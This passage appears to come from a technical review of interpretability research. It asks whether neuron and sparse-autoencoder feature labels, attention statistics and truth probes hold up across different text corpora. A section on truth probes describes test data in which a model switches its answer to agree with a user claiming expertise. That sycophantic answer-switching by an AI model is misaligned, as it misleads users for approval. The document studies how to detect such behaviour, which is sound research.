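Beating pure chance is weak evidence of a shared meaning, though, because some tokens may pass easily in every corpus, for instance because they are frequent and their counts are less noisy. Even if passing in one corpus were independent of passing in the others, the observed single-corpus rates would lead us to expect 0.5% of pairs to pass in all four. Whether the trends rise or fall together is better evidence. If the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, and rises and falls equally common, only one in eight of the pairs that pass everywhere would go the same way everywhere. But 0.8% of all pairs rise in all four corpora and 0.8% fall in all four, together more than three quarters of the 1.9% that pass everywhere. So BERT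 does have some directions that mean roughly the same thing across these corpora.

Only 6 to 8% of the pairs that passed in a given corpus passed in all four. The true agreement is probably higher, because a token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 in each fifth of the list, and with so few, random variation can easily break a real trend. The tokens that passed for the most neurons were quotation marks, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which are not very informative. A neuron that tracks sentence length could pass for many common words, since long sentences contain more of them.

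### Looking beyond the top activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the BERT result is a reason to use several datasets. They also attribute the result partly to looking only at the top activations, which they consider an unreliable test even on one dataset.

Their argument treats an explanation as a prediction of when a neuron is active. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the neuron and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the concept named in the explanation. Then

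$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

where IoU stands for intersection over union. Someone who reads a list of top sentences and asks how many fit the explanation is measuring recall.

Their example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for pets, which are in the first three pictures.

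| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision, although neither label covers everything the neuron responds to. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

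Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 metrics for scoring neuron explanations. In the extra labels test, they started with a correct explanation and marked random additional inputs as containing the concept until the number of marked inputs doubled. In the missing labels test, they deleted half the marks at random. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. Recall never fell when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46% of neurons when they deleted them. Five metrics passed: intersection over union (IoU), the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

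Many of the other metrics failed because most neurons and features are rarely active. If a concept occurs in one input out of a thousand, an explanation that never applies is 99.9% accurate. Even correlation failed when half of the inputs were top-activating and half were random, a common shortcut in automatic scoring. Passing is only a minimum requirement. The good metrics also require more labeling, because they need labels for inputs that do not activate the neuron as well as those that do.

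This explains why the top tens misled the annotators. It doesn't explain why the word counts also differ between corpora, since they use every sentence. A better metric also can't make up for missing text. Without the cat, the example would have five pictures, and "dog" and "pet" would both score 1 on all three measures, so separating them requires a dataset that includes cats.

Explanations can also be too specific. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations from image models, with 90 inputs per neuron. Methods that considered only the highest activations tended to produce overly specific explanations that did not describe lower activations.

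Some researchers try to avoid the problem by searching a mixed corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which includes books, code and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Every set of top prompts they checked drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and most drew on four or more. They also studied only neurons whose output weights match a particular token, which they expect to behave more consistently. They note that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. A mixed corpus makes misleading top prompts less likely, but a researcher who never separates its parts cannot see whether a neuron's apparent meaning differs between them.

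### Automatic labels for SAE features

SAEs have too many features for people to label, so a language model usually labels each one from the passages that activate it most strongly. This repeats, on a much larger scale, the procedure that misled the BERT annotators.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a feature activates on new text similar to passages that already activate it. It collects 15 such passages for each feature, has a language model write similar ones, and counts how many of the new passages activate the feature. Some features with a clear interpretation activated on few of them. In preliminary experiments, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature when the language model was also given the feature's automatically generated label.

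Labels can also depend on the style of the text used to produce them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used labels from a corpus of chat conversations. When features were used to classify properties of texts, those from a 70-billion-parameter model had higher F1 scores than those from an 8-billion-parameter model on datasets close to chat, but similar scores on other datasets. Testing only on chat would have overestimated the larger model's advantage on other text.

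### The same sentence in other words, languages and scripts

In the BERT study, changing the corpus also changed the subject matter. If the Wikipedia sample contained no questions about songs, it was not a fair test of the song-title label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) avoids this problem by varying the form of the text while keeping its meaning the same.

Karne took 300 sentences of news, instruction and travel writing from a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one alphabet into the other without loss, so the two Serbian versions differ only in their letters. A language model paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the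 Serbian. An unrelated sentence of similar length served as a control.

Karne used Google's Gemma-3-27B with a public set of SAEs, recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence, and measured the overlap between versions with the same ratio as IoU. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 between the two Serbian alphabets, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

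To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content rather than, say, punctuation. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on every other version. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
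|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

The miss rate on unrelated sentences was between 77% and 96%, so the features were selective. The feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

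The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of selection, because the test included only features that were active on one English and one Russian version, which favours other versions in those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), while at layer 16 there was no clear difference. The difference also grew with depth in smaller Gemma models. Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four forms in training data, which fits the result, but it also splits into about 15% more tokens than the Latin version. Karne found that this token difference had little relation to the overlap between feature sets, but did not report the same check for the miss rates.

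Because features are read only at the last token, a feature that activates on "skier" in the middle of a sentence but is inactive by the end counts as a miss. Differences in word order could therefore explain some misses between languages, but not those between alphabets.

The labels also matter less to the measurement than the title suggests. They only decide which features enter the test, and leaving out this step gave almost the same ratios between the alphabets. Two different labelling models gave ratios of 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53. The test measures how consistently features respond to the same meaning, and when a feature responds inconsistently, any label that simply names a topic will describe it inconsistently too.

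Karne then read 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions of the sentence even though the concept was absent. For example, a feature labelled "historical events" was active on a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. Many misses therefore come from labels that never fully described the feature, even in English. A single annotator did this check and could see the layer and the alphabet.

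### Coffee, coffins and poison

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) chose individual features and wrote text to challenge their labels. They aimed to reproduce results that the AI company Anthropic had reported for one of its own models. For this they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer.

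The basic result held. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation was higher for sentences more closely related to coffee.

Other labels did not match what their features responded to. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". One labeled as Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active on text about a photographer setting a camera's exposure.

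Suppose a neuron responds to both "coffee" and "coffins". The label "references to coffee" would fit its activations on any number of restaurant reviews, but a collection of ghost stories would probably show the label to be wrong within a few pages. The second corpus needs to include text for which the competing descriptions make different predictions, and a larger corpus of the same style may not contain any.

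Some features depended on the surrounding words in ways that were not clear from their labels. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" alone, but was active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Another coffee feature was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which fits its label more easily. For features like these, cutting a corpus into short passages could change the result even if the words stayed the same.

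Ronge and colleagues also found activations with no apparent connection to meaning. A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Several others, including one for weight loss, were most active on the marker that opens every text. Running the test again on another corpus would reproduce this peak, because the marker opens those texts too. Researchers can catch both problems by reporting how often a feature is active and by leaving the marker out of the ranking.

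The team picked these examples, so they do not show how common such failures are. The same model has both kinds of coffee feature, so good performance in three languages does not rule out confusion over spelling.

### From the label to the computation

Testing a feature on different texts can refute or narrow its label, and a label that holds on varied text is a better guide to when the feature will be active. The label may still not distinguish that feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 hand-labelled features and finds only 235 different labels, with "plural nouns" covering 101 features. Confirming that label on new text would not show how those 101 features differ or why the model has so many.

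An inactive feature does not show that the model has missed the concept either. Karne notes that a more general feature may be active in its place. The model would then still represent the Serbian sentence as being about a skier, and only the description of the one feature would not hold.

Re-runs also show only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the output. Oikarinen and colleagues treat explaining these as different problems that may need different descriptions. Studying the effect on the output requires changing the activation. When Ronge and colleagues turned down the "coff" feature while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The intervention removed the spelling but kept the idea, which supports the interpretation that the feature represents letters. Such results are not always as clear. Turning up a tennis feature changed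 the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a higher setting.

Neo and colleagues did a similar check on attention heads. They had labelled each head by the contexts in which it activates a neuron for a certain word, such as "as" in "as early as". Setting a head's output to zero lowered the word's probability more in prompts where the head had been active than in other prompts, so the heads contribute to the prediction. But the drop was small, possibly because other heads have the same effect or compensate when one is removed. A head's label can therefore be accurate on every corpus even if the model would make nearly the same predictions without that head.

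## Measuring attention on one corpus and predicting another

Researchers can also test, without labels, whether measurements from one corpus predict what the model computes on another. Adler and colleagues did this for attention in September 2026, using modern web text, Wikipedia and books published before 1919. Earlier work had also averaged attention over a corpus. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) analysed GPT-2's attention over a large corpus and found that it matches grammatical relations best in the middle layers. They were studying syntax rather than whether averages carry over to other text.

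### From attention weights to a prediction

A token type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October". Each occurrence of it in a text has its own vector at each layer, because the model keeps adding information from the context. The type's centroid at a layer is the average of these vectors over all its occurrences in a corpus. Adler and colleagues try to predict how the centroids change from layer to layer.

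They start with the attention weights. When the model processes a token of type $s$, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. Let $A_{st}$ be the part that lands on tokens of type $t$, which is zero if there are none. Averaging over all occurrences of $s$ in the corpus gives

$$P_{st}=\text{average of }A_{st}$$

Suppose "was" occurs once in each of four texts, and "October" comes before it in only one, where "October" gets a weight of 0.2. Then $P_{st}$ is 0.05. It would also be 0.05 if "October" came before "was" in all four texts and always got a weight of 0.05. So $P_{st}$ depends both on how often two words occur together and on how strongly the head connects them when they do. It could differ between old books and web text even if the head weighted every pair of words the same way in both.

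The table of $P_{st}$ for all pairs of types is the head's kernel. To get from attention to vectors, the method also needs the head's value map $v$, which determines what the head copies from a token. The main formula is

$$\hat{z}_s=\sum_t P_{st}\,v(c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the centroid of type $t$ and $\hat{z}_s$ is what the head should add to type $s$ on average. The formula makes two simplifications. It assumes that how much attention a token gets is unrelated to what the head copies from it in that particular context, and that applying $v$ to an average vector gives about the same result as averaging $v$ over the occurrences.

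The prediction then runs through the whole model. It begins with the input embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to types before any context comes in. At each layer $\ell$, it adds up the contributions of all heads $h$ and applies the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Leaving out normalisation,

$$m_s=\hat{c}_s^{\,\ell}+\sum_h \hat{z}_s^{\,\ell h},\qquad \hat{c}_s^{\,\ell+1}=m_s+\text{MLP}(m_s)$$

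The output of each layer is the input to the next. After the kernels are computed, the method uses no more text and doesn't correct its predictions with measured centroids, so errors can build up. The largest source of error is the MLP, which the method applies once to an average instead of to every occurrence.

The score is the cosine similarity between predicted and measured centroids, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Adler and colleagues first subtract the mean of all centroids, because the centroids share a large component that would give almost any prediction a high score. They then average the similarity over types and layers.

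On OpenWebText, the method scored 0.907 for GPT-2 small and 0.830 for Gemma-2 2B, a newer model from Google. Three of the alternatives they tried are useful for reading the cross-corpus results:

| Method on OpenWebText | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured kernel | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Counts of words that occur close together, in place of the kernel | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Context-free baseline: each type run through the model alone | 0.797 | 0.686 |
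| Shuffled kernel: each type gets another type's attention | 0.672 | 0.616 |

A kernel with the wrong contents does worse than no context at all, so beating the context-free baseline is a real test.

### The four-by-four grid

Adler and colleagues added FineWeb, WikiText-103 and PG-19 to OpenWebText for the cross-corpus comparison in Appendix F. They took two samples of 2 million tokens from each corpus, one to measure the kernels and one to measure the true centroids, and cut the text into 512-token windows. For each model, they used the same 1,000 types on every corpus, the most frequent ones in OpenWebText. They then used the kernels from each corpus to make predictions for all four, giving 16 combinations per model.

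The table gives the scores with 95% intervals. The context-free baseline uses no kernel, so it depends only on the test corpus.

| Model | Kernel from | Tested on OpenWebText | Tested on FineWeb | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on pre-1919 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 0.910 (0.907–0.913) | 0.912 (0.910–0.915) | 0.877 (0.873–0.881) | 0.841 (0.835–0.846) |
| GPT-2 | FineWeb | 0.900 (0.897–0.904) | 0.913 (0.911–0.916) | 0.874 (0.870–0.878) | 0.845 (0.839–0.850) |
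| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.846 (0.838–0.855) | 0.856 (0.848–0.865) | 0.904 (0.901–0.907) | 0.822 (0.812–0.831) |
| GPT-2 | Pre-1919 books | 0.826 (0.818–0.833) | 0.836 (0.828–0.842) | 0.825 (0.817–0.832) | 0.895 (0.889–0.900) |
| GPT-2 | None (context-free) | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.745 |
| Gemma-2 | OpenWebText | 0.830 (0.826–0.834) | 0.830 (0.826–0.834) | 0.786 (0.781–0.791) | 0.720 (0.713–0.726) |
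| Gemma-2 | FineWeb | 0.815 (0.810–0.820) | 0.830 (0.826–0.833) | 0.784 (0.779–0.789) | 0.720 (0.712–0.727) |
| Gemma-2 | Wikipedia | 0.777 (0.767–0.786) | 0.788 (0.779–0.797) | 0.818 (0.814–0.822) | 0.716 (0.705–0.728) |
| Gemma-2 | Pre-1919 books | 0.743 (0.734–0.752) | 0.754 (0.745–0.762) | 0.746 (0.738–0.754) | 0.782 (0.775–0.788) |
| Gemma-2 | None (context-free) | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.681 | 0.607 |

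Where the two corpora in the grid match, Adler and colleagues measured new kernels on each corpus and found that the method still worked. For both Gemma-2 and GPT-2, the kernel improves on the baseline most on the old books, where Gemma-2 scores 0.782 against a baseline of 0.607. The finding that average attention predicts centroids therefore does not depend on web text.

The other cells are transfer checks. Adler and colleagues call the generalisation strong because accuracy is generally close to that of a matched kernel and even the worst mismatched kernel beats the baseline in every column, for both models. They also note that transfer gets worse as the corpora become less alike, and that the differences within each column are statistically distinguishable.

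### How much of the gain survives transfer

A score of 0.826 sounds close to 0.910. However, GPT-2 reaches 0.799 on OpenWebText with no kernel at all, so most of the 0.826 owes nothing to the books. A more informative number is the share of the matched kernel's gain over the baseline that the transferred kernel keeps:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{transferred}-\text{baseline}}{\text{matched}-\text{baseline}}$$

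For book kernels tested on OpenWebText, this is

$$\frac{0.826-0.799}{0.910-0.799}\approx 24\%$$

In the opposite direction, from OpenWebText to the books, it is

$$\frac{0.841-0.745}{0.895-0.745}=64\%$$

The next table shows the shares for the whole grid, calculated by applying the formula to the published scores. Adler and colleagues do not report these shares. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-2 first, then the figure for Gemma-2.

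| Kernel from | Tested on OpenWebText | Tested on FineWeb | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on pre-1919 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | – | 99%, 100% | 78%, 77% | 64%, 65% |
| FineWeb | 91%, 90% | – | 76%, 75% | 67%, 65% |
| Wikipedia | 42%, 63% | 46%, 68% | – | 51%, 62% |
| Pre-1919 books | 24%, 40% | 27%, 42% | 36%, 47% | – |

Transfer between the two web corpora can fairly be called "strong", and arguably so can transfer from the web to Wikipedia. The word is hard to defend for transfer from the books to any other corpus, where more than half of the gain disappears in every case. In the same passage, Adler and colleagues claim more modestly that statistics from the books "still carry usable information" about how the model treats modern web text, and the grid supports this.

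For GPT-2, attention measured in old books predicted the web centroids about as well (0.826) as counts of neighbouring words on the web (0.834). For Gemma-2, it did slightly better than the counts (0.743 against 0.724). The attention and count figures come from separate runs, and the count version still used measured attention to set the total weight of the 1,000 types, so small differences between them mean little.

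The shares have weaknesses. If the book kernels' score varies within its interval and the other two numbers stay fixed, GPT-2's 24% could be anywhere from 17% to 31%. Cosine similarity is also a somewhat arbitrary scale, but converting the average scores to angles only changes the 24% to about 21% and the 64% to about 59%, which doesn't affect the argument. The choice of baseline matters much more. With the shuffled kernel as the zero point, the book kernels would keep about 65% of the gain on OpenWebText. The context-free baseline seems the better choice, since it is what a researcher could get without measuring attention on any corpus, and Adler and colleagues describe it as the floor that a kernel has to clear.

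### Why the books do worse as a source

Kernels from the web work better on books than kernels from books work on the web. The difference also appears in raw scores, so it is not just an effect of dividing by different gains. GPT-2's raw score falls by 0.084 when book kernels replace matched ones on OpenWebText, and by 0.054 when web kernels replace matched ones on books.

Part of the loss probably comes from differences between the corpora's centroids rather than from the kernels. If "was" has a different average vector in novels than on websites, a perfect prediction of one centroid will still miss the other. Comparing the measured centroids of two corpora directly would show how large this effect is. But the similarity between two sets of centroids is the same in both directions, so this effect can't explain the asymmetry by itself.

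The vocabulary is a likelier explanation for the asymmetry. All 1,000 types are frequent in OpenWebText, where even the least frequent makes up about one token in 10,000, or some 200 occurrences in a sample of 2 million. Some of these words must be much rarer in books from before 1919, so their rows in the kernel would rest on few examples, yet each type counts equally in the score. The intervals fit this explanation, since the interval for book kernels on OpenWebText is more than twice as wide as that for matched kernels. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test could repeat the grid with types that are frequent in all four corpora, or with a list drawn from the books, which might shrink or even reverse the asymmetry.

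The sample may also contain few books. Books in PG-19 average about 380,000 characters, based on the total size reported in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019), which introduced the corpus. At roughly four characters per token, 2 million tokens would be only about 20 whole books. If Adler and colleagues sampled whole books, a few authors with unusual habits could noticeably affect the kernels. Sampling short excerpts from many books would largely avoid this.

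### Age, style and exposure

The bottom row of the grid may reflect style as well as a century of change in English, because PG-19 differs from the web corpora in both and the grid has no recent books to help separate them. The Wikipedia kernels, which come from text close in age to OpenWebText, keep 42% of the gain on that corpus for GPT-2 and 63% for Gemma-2. Encyclopedic style and subject matter are apparently enough to lose a good part of the gain. The remaining gap between Wikipedia and the books could come from the books' age, their literary style, or the rare words. Adding a corpus of recent novels would be the most useful extension of the study.

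Exposure also differs between the corpora. OpenWebText imitates WebText, GPT-2's training corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) notes that WebText left out Wikipedia's own pages. A little Wikipedia text still got in through other sites. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 12 of 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens from WikiText-103 also occurred in WebText. GPT-2 had therefore probably seen few of these articles word for word, yet matched kernels scored 0.904 on them, nearly the same as on OpenWebText. This suggests that the method doesn't need familiar text, but exposure may still affect transfer, because Adler and colleagues did not control for how much of each corpus the two models had seen.

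### Other words, models and findings

The 1,000 types cover 66% of the tokens in OpenWebText for GPT-2 and 68% for Gemma-2. The method gives all other types one shared vector and excludes them from the score. Much of what distinguishes a Victorian novel from a website is in those rarer words, so the grid does not measure how the model represents most of the vocabulary typical of older text.

The grid also covers only two of the five models in the study. On OpenWebText, the prediction worked about as well for Qwen-3-14B as for Gemma-2, but it was weaker for Llama-3.1-8B (0.719) and failed for Llama-3.2-3B (0.499). The failure came from one early MLP, which multiplied the incoming error by 17, rather than from attention. When Adler and colleagues started each layer from the measured centroids, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.858. A poor transfer score for such a model would therefore be little evidence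 about its attention, and predicting one layer at a time would be a better test.

Adler and colleagues also use average attention to find heads whose behaviour depends strongly on context. They ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 by how far their output departs from the average, and proposed roles for several that other researchers had not described, including one that seems to carry the topic of a document. The ranking comes from OpenWebText, and the grid tests only the centroids, so we don't yet know whether the same heads would rank highest in Wikipedia or in old books. Checking this would take little work.

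### A coarser measure of attention

How well attention measurements carry over from one corpus to another depends on how much detail they keep. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured only each head's share of the model's total attention, weighted by the size of what the head copies, and ignored which word attends to which. They tested 67 models, including Gemma-2 2B, on 170 documents from 17 parts of the Pile, one of which is PG-19.

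A model's shares hardly changed with the text, as measured by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order. Its shares on a single document had an average correlation of 0.95 with its shares on all the others. When the heads were grouped into ten bands by depth, the correlation between two halves of the documents was 0.99. The 0.99 is not a test across corpora, because the random sample mixes all 17 kinds of text. The 0.95 comes closer, since most of the other documents are of a different kind, but an average over 170 documents could hide a lower correlation for the ten from old books.

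These results are compatible with the losses in the grid. A head can take the same share of attention in a novel as on a website and still connect different words, because the two texts contain different words. Researchers can probably use almost any English text to find out which heads are busy, but they should measure the kernel on the kind of text they want to describe.

A stable measure can also be unsuitable for its purpose. Maiorca and colleagues used the shares to decide how much of a long text each head should keep in memory. They measured the shares both while the model read the text normally and while it repeated the text back, and both kinds were stable from one document to the next. The shares from normal reading gave worse results than an existing method with no fixed shares, while those from repetition worked much better.

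## Moving probes between datasets

Adler and colleagues could compare attention across corpora without labels, but a probe needs them. Moving a probe to another dataset therefore tests both whether the model's activations represent the property in the same way there and whether the labels mean the same thing. Researchers have run this test most often on probes for truth and grammaticality.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

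A linear probe gives a weight to each number in an activation vector. Let $h_i$ be the activation for text $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. The probe gives the text a score $s_i=b+\theta\cdot h_i$, where $\theta$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual way to choose them, makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\|\theta\|^2+\operatorname{mean}_i\,\ln\left(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\right)$$

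The first term keeps the weights small, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher sets, and the second grows when scores have the wrong sign. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average activation of the false texts from that of the true ones and uses the difference as $\theta$. Both methods produce one direction in activation space, and a text's score depends on how far its activation lies along that direction. Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to read activations from, and they often use the last token.

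Most of the transfer checks below report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true text scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three true texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The true text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

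AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the new dataset were 2 points higher, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 the probe would classify every statement as true. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC on a new dataset but low accuracy.

### Reading a transfer table

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They then tested the probes on four other datasets. These are their AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B:

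| Probe trained on | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | FEVER (fact-checking) | HaluEval (hallucinations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| The test dataset itself | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The second row gives scores for a probe refitted on each dataset, which show how well a probe of this kind can do there. The datasets differ in difficulty, so it makes sense to compare scores within a column. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, the TruthfulQA probe's gain over chance is between a third and a half of the refitted probe's.

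The 0.18 on HaluEval is a different kind of failure, because a probe that measured something unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5. This probe ranks the incorrect answer higher in 82% of pairs, so whatever cue it learned to associate with correct answers in TruthfulQA is associated with incorrect ones in HaluEval. Reversing the sign would turn 0.18 into 0.82, but a researcher would need labels from HaluEval to know that the sign should be reversed. Cho and colleagues take such a score as a sign of a direction that is "present but pointed elsewhere", but that would only explain a score near 0.5, and they do not identify the cue that reversed.

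Chance alone can explain scores slightly below 0.5. With 100 true and 100 false texts, a useless probe will score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases.

Negation gives a clearer case of reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards, but on negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. A probe that detects only whether the city and country match would produce this result, because a matching pair makes a negated sentence false.

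In the middle layers, probes trained on the affirmative sentences also worked on the negated ones. Poulis and colleagues separated a direction that depends on negation from one that does not. At layer 7, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the other about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and after that the negation-independent direction explained more. A team that had probed only layer 7 would have reported that truth probes fail on negation, even though they generalise in the middle layers.

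### The dispute over truth probes

A truth probe that worked on any text could flag a model's false statements without human checking. Early studies disagreed about whether a single direction could work this broadly. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that it cannot. They had Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from seven datasets, and used a language model to judge the answers. Correctness probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but probes for biology and for mathematics problems mostly worked only on their own subject.

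The probes' directions also differed, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs. The exceptions included the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity of over 0.7. When Azizian and colleagues forced most weights to zero, the probes for most pairs of datasets shared less than 15% of the positions they used.

"Orthogonal" seems too strong here. Two random directions among the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.3 or 0.4 is much higher than expected for unrelated directions. However, activations vary more along some directions than others, so probes fitted to shuffled labels would be a better baseline than random directions.

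*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer, at least for some kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

Two kinds of lying were exceptions, and probes for the five ordinary types scored only about 0.55 on them. In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science or mathematics question one way, then switched to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asked for statements by a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the request and counted as the lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

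The labels explain the 0.28, since a probe that associates true statements with lying will rank ordinary statements the wrong way round. The ordinary probes' score of about 0.55 is harder to explain, because if they tracked only literal truth, they should have scored close to 0 on the inverted set. The instruction to play a dishonest person probably changes the activations as well as the labels.

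Transfer also depended on how the model had been trained. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model but 0.62 in the chat version. Qwen models showed a similar difference only when Ying and colleagues penalised large weights more heavily.

The two teams were partly studying different things. The labels in the seven-dataset study mark whether a model's own answer is right, while the five truth types concern statements that someone else supplied. A model could consistently represent whether supplied statements are true but poorly represent whether its own answers are right, because if it had registered an error, it might not have made it.

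Probes also depend on the prompt and on how difficult the statements are. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new probe directions were almost orthogonal to the old ones. A probe trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the gap.

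### Whether poor transfer rules out a shared direction

Ying and colleagues reply that it does not. A probe trained on one dataset picks up any mixture of directions that separates the labels there. Some of these directions may be shared across datasets and others specific to that one, and the specific ones can make the probe less accurate on other datasets.

They make a similar point about cosines. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so two probes can differ greatly in weights that barely affect any score. Their alternative measure takes this into account:

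$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Take the weights $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, the new measure is

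$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}\approx0.98$$

and the probes give nearly the same scores. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The 98% is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes with highly correlated scores rank texts in much the same way. Computing the formula requires a probe fitted on the test dataset, so it cannot predict transfer to a dataset without labels. The result still shows that a low cosine is weak evidence that two probes measure different things.

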